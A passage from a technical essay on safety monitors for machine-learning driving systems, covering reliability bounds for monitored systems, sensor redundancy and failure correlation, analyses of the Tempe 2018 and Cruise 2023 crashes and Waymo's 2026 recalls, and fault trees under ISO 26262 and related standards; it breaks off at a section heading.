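It is therefore tempting to measure the two parts separately and multiply the results. One version uses the hazard rate, which is how often the driving software causes a hazardous situation, and the monitor's coverage:

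accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

If the software causes a hazard once in 1,000 hours and the monitor resolves 99% of hazards, an accident happens once in 100,000 hours. Measuring the hazard rate and the monitor's success rate takes far less testing than counting accidents. After a software update, testers would apparently have to remeasure only the hazard rate.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this saving illusory. The formula is correct if both numbers come from the same driver. But coverage is an average over the hazards that one driver causes, and a retrained driver causes different ones.

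### Five stages of one driver

Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands in the CARLA simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was conventional software that stayed the same throughout. It compared successive scans from a LiDAR, which the network did not use, to estimate how fast objects were approaching. If the car came too close to an obstacle to brake safely, the monitor applied the emergency brake.

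At each stage, the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination. The researchers first let it drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed its recorded commands with the monitor running, but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this limit, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

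The table shows the results at the default traffic level, with 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 1 and 2, coverage did not change, so the simple calculation would have given the right answer. Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the monitored car crashed slightly more often. On balance, training removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Over 1,000 km, the stage 2 driver would crash 500 times without the monitor, which would prevent 380 of those crashes and leave 120. The stage 5 driver would crash 290 times, and the monitor would prevent 165 and leave 125.

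With twice as many vehicles on the road, the monitored car crashed clearly more often with the better driver. From stage 2 to stage 5, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.69 to 0.51 per km, but coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Crashes with the monitor therefore rose by 18%, from 0.173 to 0.204 per km. They rose by 14% with twice as many pedestrians, and by the same percentage with twice as many vehicles and pedestrians.

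The monitored stage 5 car crashed an average of 0.174 times per km across the four traffic levels. A prediction combining the car's stage 5 hazard rate with the monitor's coverage measured at stage 2 would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

### Why coverage fell

Suppose every hazard is either easy or hard, and the monitor resolves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. This split is invented, since the paper does not divide its crashes this way, but it reproduces the paper's figures for default traffic.

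| | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy hazards per km | 0.40 | 0.153 |
| Hard hazards per km | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The monitor's coverage of each kind of hazard is the same in both columns. Overall coverage falls only because the better driver avoids most of the easy hazards, so a larger share of the remaining ones is hard. If the number of hard hazards also rises, as it does here, the monitored car can become less safe.

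### How far the result carries

Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect can happen and do not expect the same figures on real roads. Their simulated car was immature and, even at its best, crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. This gave the researchers the many crashes they wanted to count, but a mature car may improve in a different way. All five stages also came from a single training run, so the experiment cannot show how common the effect is.

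The paper gives no margins of error. Each traffic level had 600 runs per stage, with at most one crash per run. A gap of 18% between two stages could therefore arise by chance in roughly one comparison in ten. The fall in coverage is far too large to be due to chance, so it is the stronger result.

The set-up also left out accidents the monitor itself might cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. Terrosi and colleagues note that a driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake. Further training could then increase such accidents too.

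In another simulation, a better driver did not weaken the monitor. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer checked a learned planner's trajectories and replaced the unsafe ones. It cut collisions by 95%, and they stayed close to zero at every stage of the planner's training. If a monitor resolves nearly every kind of hazard, a change in the mix of hazards makes little difference. The layer also increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

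### Mobileye's case for two sensing systems

A second shortcut is to multiply two failure rates. Mobileye, the company behind RSS, does this to argue for independent sensing. One of its subsystems uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and LiDAR. Each detects everything the car needs to know about and builds its own model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye, the probability that both subsystems miss a critical object is then the product of their individual probabilities of missing it.

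*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, gives a goal of at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, compared with one injury accident in about 50,000 hours for a human driver. If each of two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Developers can test a subsystem to the 10,000-hour standard in a few months with 100 cars, but testing the whole system directly would take tens of billions of miles.

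The physical argument is that different sensors fail for different reasons. Weast's examples are mud on a camera lens and metal plates on the road that cause radar errors. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. To keep the subsystems separate, the company ran one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and LiDAR.

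Separate sensors do remove some common causes, but the calculation needs almost complete independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two subsystems that each fail with a small probability *p*:

probability that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the subsystems' failures, which is zero if they fail independently and one if they always fail together. The table applies the formula to Weast's example, where *p* is one in 10,000 per hour.

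| Correlation | Average time between joint failures |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
| 0.6 | 17,000 hours |
| 1 | 10,000 hours |

A correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 100 times as frequent as the product of the two rates. Reaching the goal of 10 million hours would require a correlation below about 0.0009.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classify images. When the two networks had different training data, designs and starting values, the correlation was 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for small photographs. Using different training data reduced it most, and changing the design hardly affected it. In another test, networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to justify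 the reduction in testing.

These were toy problems, and the networks were wrong on roughly 10% of the letters and a third of the photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly apply to cameras, LiDAR and radar, whose failures may be much less correlated. But that has to be demonstrated, and they calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The saving Mobileye hopes for therefore depends on engineering arguments for independence that tests of each subsystem alone cannot confirm.

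*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which checks safety constraints separately for each sensor channel. The framework requires each channel to keep its original level of integrity even when others back it up. If the car violates the constraints of two or more channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. An obstacle that only one channel detects would not trigger the fallback, so several channels missing the same obstacle would still be a problem.

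*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also no longer treats a low failure rate as sufficient. It adds a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks, but this does not show whether the failures are independent.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Two systems can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1% of driving hours are hard, for example because of low sun on a wet road. In a hard hour, the driving software and its backup each fail independently with probability 10%. In all other hours, neither fails.

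Each system then fails in one hour out of 1,000, and both fail in the same hour with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the one-in-a-million probability obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates, even though neither system affects the other. Failures happen only in hard hours, so when one system fails, the other's probability of failing in that hour is 10% instead of 0.1%.

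The general formula is

probability that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure probabilities. The covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both systems. It is positive if they tend to share difficult situations, and engineers usually have no way to estimate it.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The second is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have none. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely the simple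 system is to contain any fault, rather than how often it fails.

They later extend the argument to a complex system with a monitor. Let *p* be the probability that the driving software fails dangerously in a given hour, and *q* the probability that the monitor is imperfect. A perfect monitor always prevents the accident, however long it runs. Assume for now that the software and the monitor share no components. The derivation has four steps.

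1. An accident happens only if the driving software fails and the monitor does not prevent the accident.
2. A perfect monitor would have prevented it, so the monitor must be imperfect.
3. The probability of an accident is therefore at most the probability that the driving software fails and the monitor is imperfect.
4. Whether the monitor is imperfect was settled when engineers built it and does not change from hour to hour. If *p* and *q* are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether the driving software will fail in the next hour. The two events are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

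This gives

probability of an accident ≤ *pq*

The result is a bound because step 3 makes the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect monitor fails every time the driving software does. The bound therefore holds even if hard situations cause the monitor's faults to appear in exactly the hours when the driving software fails.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the independence with two urns. One contains all the situations the system may face, with a black ball for each situation in which the complex part fails. The other contains all the programs the developers of the simple part might have written, with a black ball for each faulty program. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. By contrast, when engineers multiply the failure rates of two systems, both systems face the same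 situation, so there is only one draw.

### A numerical case

Suppose the driving software fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1% probability of being imperfect. The bound is then one accident in 100,000 hours, the same figure as in the earlier calculation with 99% coverage. But a monitor with 99% coverage misses one hazard in 100 from a particular driver, while a monitor that is perfect with 99% probability most likely misses none from any driver. Retraining the driving software therefore leaves *q* unchanged, and engineers have to update only *p*.

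The risk is also shared across the fleet, because cars of the same model run the same monitor software and would all have the same design fault. The average of one accident in 100,000 hours combines a 99% probability that the fleet has no accidents of this kind with a 1% probability that the monitor is faulty. If it is faulty, in the worst case every car has an accident once in 1,000 hours, so a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive one hour a day would have ten accidents a day.

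Failures with a cause common to both parts need a separate term in the estimate. In Littlewood and Rushby's example of two shutdown systems, the complex one fails on one demand in 1,000, the simple one is imperfect with probability 1%, and a common cause defeats both on one demand in 100,000. Together they fail on about two demands in 100,000, and the common cause accounts for half of those failures. For a monitored vehicle, this term includes failures of shared sensors. If the driving software and the monitor use the same LiDAR, the LiDAR's dangerous failures add directly to the accident rate, and improving the monitor's software cannot reduce them.

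A mathematical proof lowers *q* but does not make it zero, because the specification or the proof's assumptions may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible for a simple, thoroughly verified system. They admit that people have little experience estimating such probabilities.

Testing alone cannot distinguish a perfect monitor from one that almost never fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow the monitor to be nearly perfect, with a failure probability below a small number *ε*. The bound becomes *pq* + *ε*(1 − *q*). If *ε* is one in a million per hour, the bound in the example rises from 10 to about 11 accidents per million hours.

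### When the two probabilities are uncertain

The bound holds for known values of *p* and *q*, but in practice a safety assessor has only estimates. The errors in these estimates may be related. If the driving software fails unexpectedly in tests, for instance, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less too.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how much doubt about two estimates can raise the probability of failure that an assessor must assume. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *p* is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that *q* is below one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives one in ten million. But each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, and both may be wrong together. If the assessor cannot rule out any value of *p* or *q* in that case,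 the lowest figure the assessor can safely claim for the probability of failure is about 5%.

The safe figure improves greatly if the assessor can rule out very high values of *p* and *q*. If *p* is certainly below one in 1,000 and *q* certainly below one in ten, it falls to about one in 100,000, which is still 100 times the simple product. Littlewood and Povyakalo quote the statistician William Kruskal's warning not to "multiply lightly."

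### What "perfect" means for a monitor with a limited envelope

A monitor can be perfect only for a stated set of failures. Perception Simplex does not react when the planner ignores a reported obstacle, so it is certainly imperfect as protection against every kind of collision, and *q* = 1. The bound then implies only that the accident rate is no higher than it would be without the monitor.

The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment is not a candidate for perfection either, since it let through at least about a quarter of the crashes at every stage. Their results are therefore consistent with the bound, and show what can happen with such a monitor.

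To get a useful figure for a monitor with a limited envelope, engineers can divide the driving software's failures into two groups. Let *p*ᵢ be the rate of failures inside the envelope and *p*ₒ the rate of those outside. If the monitor causes no accidents itself, then

accident rate ≤ *p*ᵢ*q* + *p*ₒ

Here *q* is the probability that the monitor fails to do what its theorem guarantees inside the envelope. Joint faults count towards *p*ᵢ only if the theorem covers them. A missed obstacle combined with a planner fault would count towards *p*ᵢ for Certified Control but towards *p*ₒ for Perception Simplex.

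The sensors' limits also have to go into *p*ₒ. Littlewood and Rushby point out that perfection cannot include the match between the monitored property and the real danger, because that match varies from one situation to the next. Their example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, as specified, triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. A car monitor that brakes correctly for every LiDAR echo can likewise be perfect by its specification and still miss an obstacle in fog.

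Suppose the driving software fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, with 60% of the failures inside the envelope, and *q* is 1%. In a million hours, the monitor lets through at most six of the 600 failures inside the envelope, while all 400 failures outside it may cause accidents. The bound is therefore 406 accidents, and a flawless monitor would lower it only to 400.

Suppose further training halves the number of failures to 500, with 50 inside the envelope and 450 outside. The bound rises to 450.5 accidents, although the driver fails half as often. The monitor's proof is still valid, but after each round of training, testers have to measure again how many failures lie outside the envelope.

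## Two road accidents with combined faults: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Two crashes of automated cars left enough public data to trace, step by step, how faults in several components combined.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (20 m/s). It was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

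| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
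| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gently |

The software tracked an object at the woman's position for 5.6 seconds but never predicted that it would cross the road. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on an assumed goal, which depended on the object's classification. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. For a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it could infer a crossing from the observed movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

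Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no velocity, so the object appeared to stand still. If the label then lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the assumed goal to predict that the object would travel straight along its lane. Neither prediction had the object crossing the car's path.

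The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, Uber had programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same two limits. It could not, so it planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

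Two safeguards, the Volvo's factory pedestrian-braking system and the operator, might still have helped. The braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from two systems. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. The operator looked down from six seconds before impact until about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

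### Separating the faults in Tempe

The changing labels, the discarded history and the wrong predictions were perception faults, if path prediction counts as part of perception. The plan to steer around a stationary object was a reasonable response to wrong data. The planner's own faults were the one-second delay, the low braking limits and the rule against braking hard only to make a collision less severe, all of which were design decisions. The monitoring faults were the disabled factory automatic braking and the inattentive operator. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

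The planning faults would have done no harm if perception had been correct in time. The car needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It still had that much room 2.2 seconds before impact, so the software detected the danger one second too late.

The table lists single corrections. The results in the last column are inferences, since nobody can rerun the crash.

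| Correction | Evidence | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive operator | Clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds | No collision, or a milder one |
| Factory brakes left on | Volvo's simulation avoided 17 of 20 variants | No collision, or one below 10 mph |
| Correct path prediction | Uber's simulation with later software braked over 4 seconds before impact | No collision |
| No one-second delay, same braking limits | Calculation from recorded speeds | Collision at 30 to 35 mph |

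Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the factory system's pedestrian braking was specified only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time. But the NTSB also cites a closed-course test in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The factory braking system is therefore the correction with the best evidence. Uber's simulation is harder to interpret because the later software combined several changes. It kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay.

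Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car was about 22 m from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if applied immediately. Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe.

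### Which guarantees would have applied in Tempe

A Simplex or RSS monitor assumes correct perception, and that assumption would have failed in the Tempe crash. Using Uber's object list, the monitor would probably have detected no danger until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the list first placed the woman partly in the car's lane. The car was then 28 m away and needed 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², which left almost no time to react.

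Perception Simplex might not have braked for the woman in Tempe, although that crash was one of those that motivated it. Uber's object list contained an object throughout, and if the listed position was accurate enough, the monitor would have left the response to the planner. The guarantee also did not cover her because she was walking.

Certified Control does not depend on labels. Its monitor would have rejected the clear-road certificate once LiDAR points on the woman or her bicycle appeared in the lane, again about 1.5 seconds before impact. Full braking could have stopped the car in 21 m, leaving about a third of a second for delays in the monitor and the brakes. The crash would probably have been much milder, and a fast enough monitor might have prevented it. The theorem guarantees neither outcome, because the certificate cannot rule out someone walking into the lane as the car approaches.

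A theorem that covered this crash would have to assume that any object beside the lane could move into it at walking speed. The car would then have to slow down for every such object that might be a person, including many that never move.

### San Francisco: a second movement after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

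Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the firm's analysis with a California regulator, with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timelines with those of a second investigation and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. If they do, Exponent's findings against Cruise deserve more trust than its findings in Cruise's favour.

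| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel motion and starts to stop the taxi |
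| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was occupying the space ahead.

Exponent's own calculation suggests that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by reacting to the first collision, although Exponent concludes that it might have hit her even then. To prevent contact, the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. Braking only in response to her landing would have required an instant reaction. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that moment, which is ample time for software to start braking. Koopman similarly argues that the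 taxi had the information to recognise a dangerous situation in the next lane and did not use it.

### Why the taxi moved again

The software registered the collision but classified the frontal impact as a side impact. It used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the taxi had been hit. The taxi's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its LiDAR sensors, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software located her beside the taxi.

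The software would have chosen an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it chose the less severe response of moving to the outermost lane and stopping there. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and drove on with the pedestrian underneath.

According to Exponent, the false side impact was the root cause of the second movement, and the map error contributed. Their combined effect can be inferred from the rules that Exponent describes:

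| | Map correct | Lane edge wrong in the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact recognised as frontal | Taxi stays put | Taxi stays put |
| Impact mistaken for a side impact | Taxi stays put | Taxi drives on |

This is a joint fault, because correcting either part would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. The software needed the pedestrian's position, and recognising her as a pedestrian would not have been enough. Its intermittent classification of her made no difference at this stage, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response.

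The map error and the wrong impact location were perception faults in a broad sense, because they gave the planner false information about the surroundings. Ignoring the likely collision in the next lane was a planning fault. So was the rule that let the taxi move after hitting what might be a person, before locating them.

Monitoring was also inadequate. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout the second movement. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and nothing else checked for a person under the taxi. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for malfunctions would not have kept the taxi still.

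Such a monitor did stop the taxi, almost by accident. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, and one wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the taxi. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. A short compulsory wait would probably have let them keep it stationary.

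### "Stop safely" is also an assumption

RSS largely does not cover the first impact, because a person thrown into the lane by another car exceeds any ordinary limit on a pedestrian's movement.

Most of the guarantees depend on the fallback. In San Francisco, the taxi's second movement was the fallback, and it injured the pedestrian further. It would have been safe if the pedestrian had been beside the taxi and clear of its wheels. The guarantees assume that the software knows the state from which the fallback starts, and in this case it did not.

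Fallback-Safe MPC comes closest to addressing this problem, because its fallback may use only the measurements that remain reliable after a perception failure. Cruise's manoeuvre relied on tracking data and a map, and both were wrong. Under Fallback-Safe MPC's rule, a taxi that has just lost track of a person would have to keep its brakes on, which requires no information about the surroundings. But the theorem would apply only if the designers had treated a person disappearing under the taxi as a perception failure, and if an alarm had sounded before the taxi moved again.

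A second obstacle detector might not have helped. The LiDAR sensors could not see under the taxi, so a detector that used them would have found no obstacle there. A clear-road certificate could also have passed, because the road ahead may well have been clear.

The industry calls the end state of such a fallback a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the underlying standard requires only that the vehicle be stable and stopped, not that its risk be as low as possible. Reaching that state can itself be dangerous. Braking in the lane requires working brakes and enough room behind the car. Pulling over also requires a correct map, a clear path and knowledge of whether anyone is next to or under the car.

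Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced its decision to design taxis that move out of traffic. A stationary car can also delay an ambulance. After a crash, however, Koopman considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified, and argues that no car should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known. In this case, the emergency crew that arrived eight minutes later asked Cruise to keep the taxi still.

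As in Certified Control, the car would need evidence that moving is safe. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, so designers would have to decide how long it may wait and who can release it.

### Waymo's construction-zone events in 2026

Official documents do not always make it possible to separate faults this clearly. In April 2026, six of Waymo's driverless taxis entered closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles.

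Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, points to perception in the Phoenix events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company states that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs they passed. For the defect as a whole, Waymo gives a broader explanation, quoted by Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, that the cars gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. Waymo attributes the behaviour to both but does not say how much each contributed or whether they ever occurred together.

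According to Jacobs, Waymo planned to improve both how its cars detect construction zones and how they behave after detecting one, so the remedy fits either cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a May filing about flooded roads, is more specific. It describes cars that may "slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. In that case, perception has produced a warning, but the car responds inadequately.

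Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update evidently did not solve the problem. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company issued further recalls after cars again drove into closed lanes.

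A collision monitor might have accepted this behaviour even with perfect sensors, because the space between two cones can be wide enough for a car and the closed lane behind them can be empty for hundreds of metres. Whether the road is open is a separate property, which a monitor could check only if it could reliably detect closures.

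## Mapping the combinations of faults for one vehicle

Investigators could trace the faults in Tempe and San Francisco because the crashes had already happened. Before a car goes on the road, its engineers have to work out which combinations of faults could cause a crash and which of those the safety monitor covers.

### Listing the faults

Engineers usually begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they go through the components one at a time and list how each can fail, why, and what would follow. Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) did this in *HALO* for the software of a driverless race car that reaches 175 mph. They looked for three types of fault: a program stops running, data are missing or bad, or a running program produces unsafe output. The car had too few sensors to handle most sensor faults by a vote among several sensors, as aircraft often do, and the rules forbade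 adding more. Its safety software instead switches to a more reliable data source, blocks the unsafe action or stops the car.

An analysis like this has one row per fault, so it does not show combinations. If six components can each be healthy or faulty, there are six single faults, 15 pairs of faults and 63 combinations with at least one fault. If each component can fail in three ways, there are 18 single faults and 135 pairs of faults in different components. The number grows further when the order of events matters. Over ten time steps, six components can go through about 10¹⁸ different sequences of healthy and faulty states. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives this growth as one reason why nobody can compute an exact plan for every contingency.

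### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers build a fault tree by starting from the accident and working backwards, which avoids listing every combination of faults. At each step, they ask what could have caused the event above. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough and with an AND gate if all are needed.

Suppose a car with Perception Simplex approaches a stationary obstacle on its path. In a simplified tree, the car hits the obstacle if

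- the planner ignores obstacles, or
- the neural obstacle detector and the safety layer's geometric detector both miss the obstacle, or
- the neural detector misses the obstacle and the brakes fail.

Each line is a cut set, a set of faults that together cause the accident. All three are minimal, because removing any one fault from a set would prevent the accident.

Minimal cut sets show where the risk comes from. Suppose the planner ignores the obstacle once in 100,000 approaches, the neural detector misses it once in 1,000, the geometric detector once in 10,000, and the brakes fail once in a million. If the faults are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 10⁻⁵ (the planner alone), 10⁻⁷ (both detectors) and 10⁻⁹ (the neural detector and the brakes). The planner accounts for 99% of the total, so a better geometric detector would barely reduce the risk.

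Detectors that share a part do not fail independently. If both detectors need the same LiDAR, engineers enter the LiDAR's failure as a separate event under both of them, and that event forms a cut set by itself.

Cut sets also assume that an extra fault never makes things better. This is false for Perception Simplex, because its monitor brakes only for obstacles the neural detector missed. The cut set containing only the planner implies that every larger combination with a planner fault also ends in a crash, even one in which the monitor brakes. The exact condition for the first line is that the planner ignores obstacles and the neural detector has reported this one. Leaving out the detector condition slightly overestimates the total risk, which does little harm, but it would put a wrong entry in a map of combinations.

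### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, classifies hardware faults by whether they need company to cause harm:

- A single-point fault leads directly to a hazard, and no safety mechanism covers the component.
- A multiple-point fault causes harm only in combination with other, independent faults.
- A latent fault is a multiple-point fault that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices in time.

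At its highest integrity level, the standard sets a target of 99% for a measure of protection against single-point faults and 90% for a similar measure covering latent faults.

Software can have the equivalent of a latent fault. If the geometric detector in a Perception Simplex car stops finding obstacles, the car drives no differently as long as the neural detector still finds them. The published procedure checks only for obstacles that the geometric detector finds and the neural detector misses. Engineers could add the reverse check and inspect the geometric detector if, within its guaranteed range, it often misses obstacles that the neural detector reports. Some of these disagreements would be false reports from the neural detector, so a single one would prove little.

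ISO 26262 normally treats combinations of three or more faults as safe, unless the vehicle's safety concept shows that they matter. This is reasonable for hardware, because three independent hardware faults rarely coincide. The Tempe crash shows the limits of this reasoning. It probably took three failings together: the wrong path prediction, the disabled factory automatic braking and the inattentive operator. The automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, so only the other two had to coincide by chance.

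The standard's calculations also apply only to random hardware faults. It addresses software bugs with rules for the development process, which don't yield a probability that a detector and a planner will be wrong at the same time.

A neural network can run exactly as programmed, on working hardware, and still misjudge an input unlike its training data (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022, *Monitoring of Perception Systems*). Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards of this kind, developers are expected to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, under which a function that works as built is not good enough. They are also expected to reduce the number of hazardous situations, including those not yet discovered. Looking for triggering conditions helps identify joint faults, because one condition can cause errors in several components. For example, low sun may hide both a pedestrian and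 a lane line from the same camera.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It adds requirements for training data, for a documented argument that the AI component is safe enough, and for monitoring the component after release. Developers still have to work out which combinations of errors a given monitor covers.

For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes how to use a run-time monitor to limit an untrusted function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need a level of assurance that matches the hazard, while the untrusted function can have less. The standard also includes a component that checks input data before the monitor uses them. In a car, the equivalent would check the LiDAR scan, which Perception Simplex assumes to be correct.

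### How many faults can consistency checks identify?

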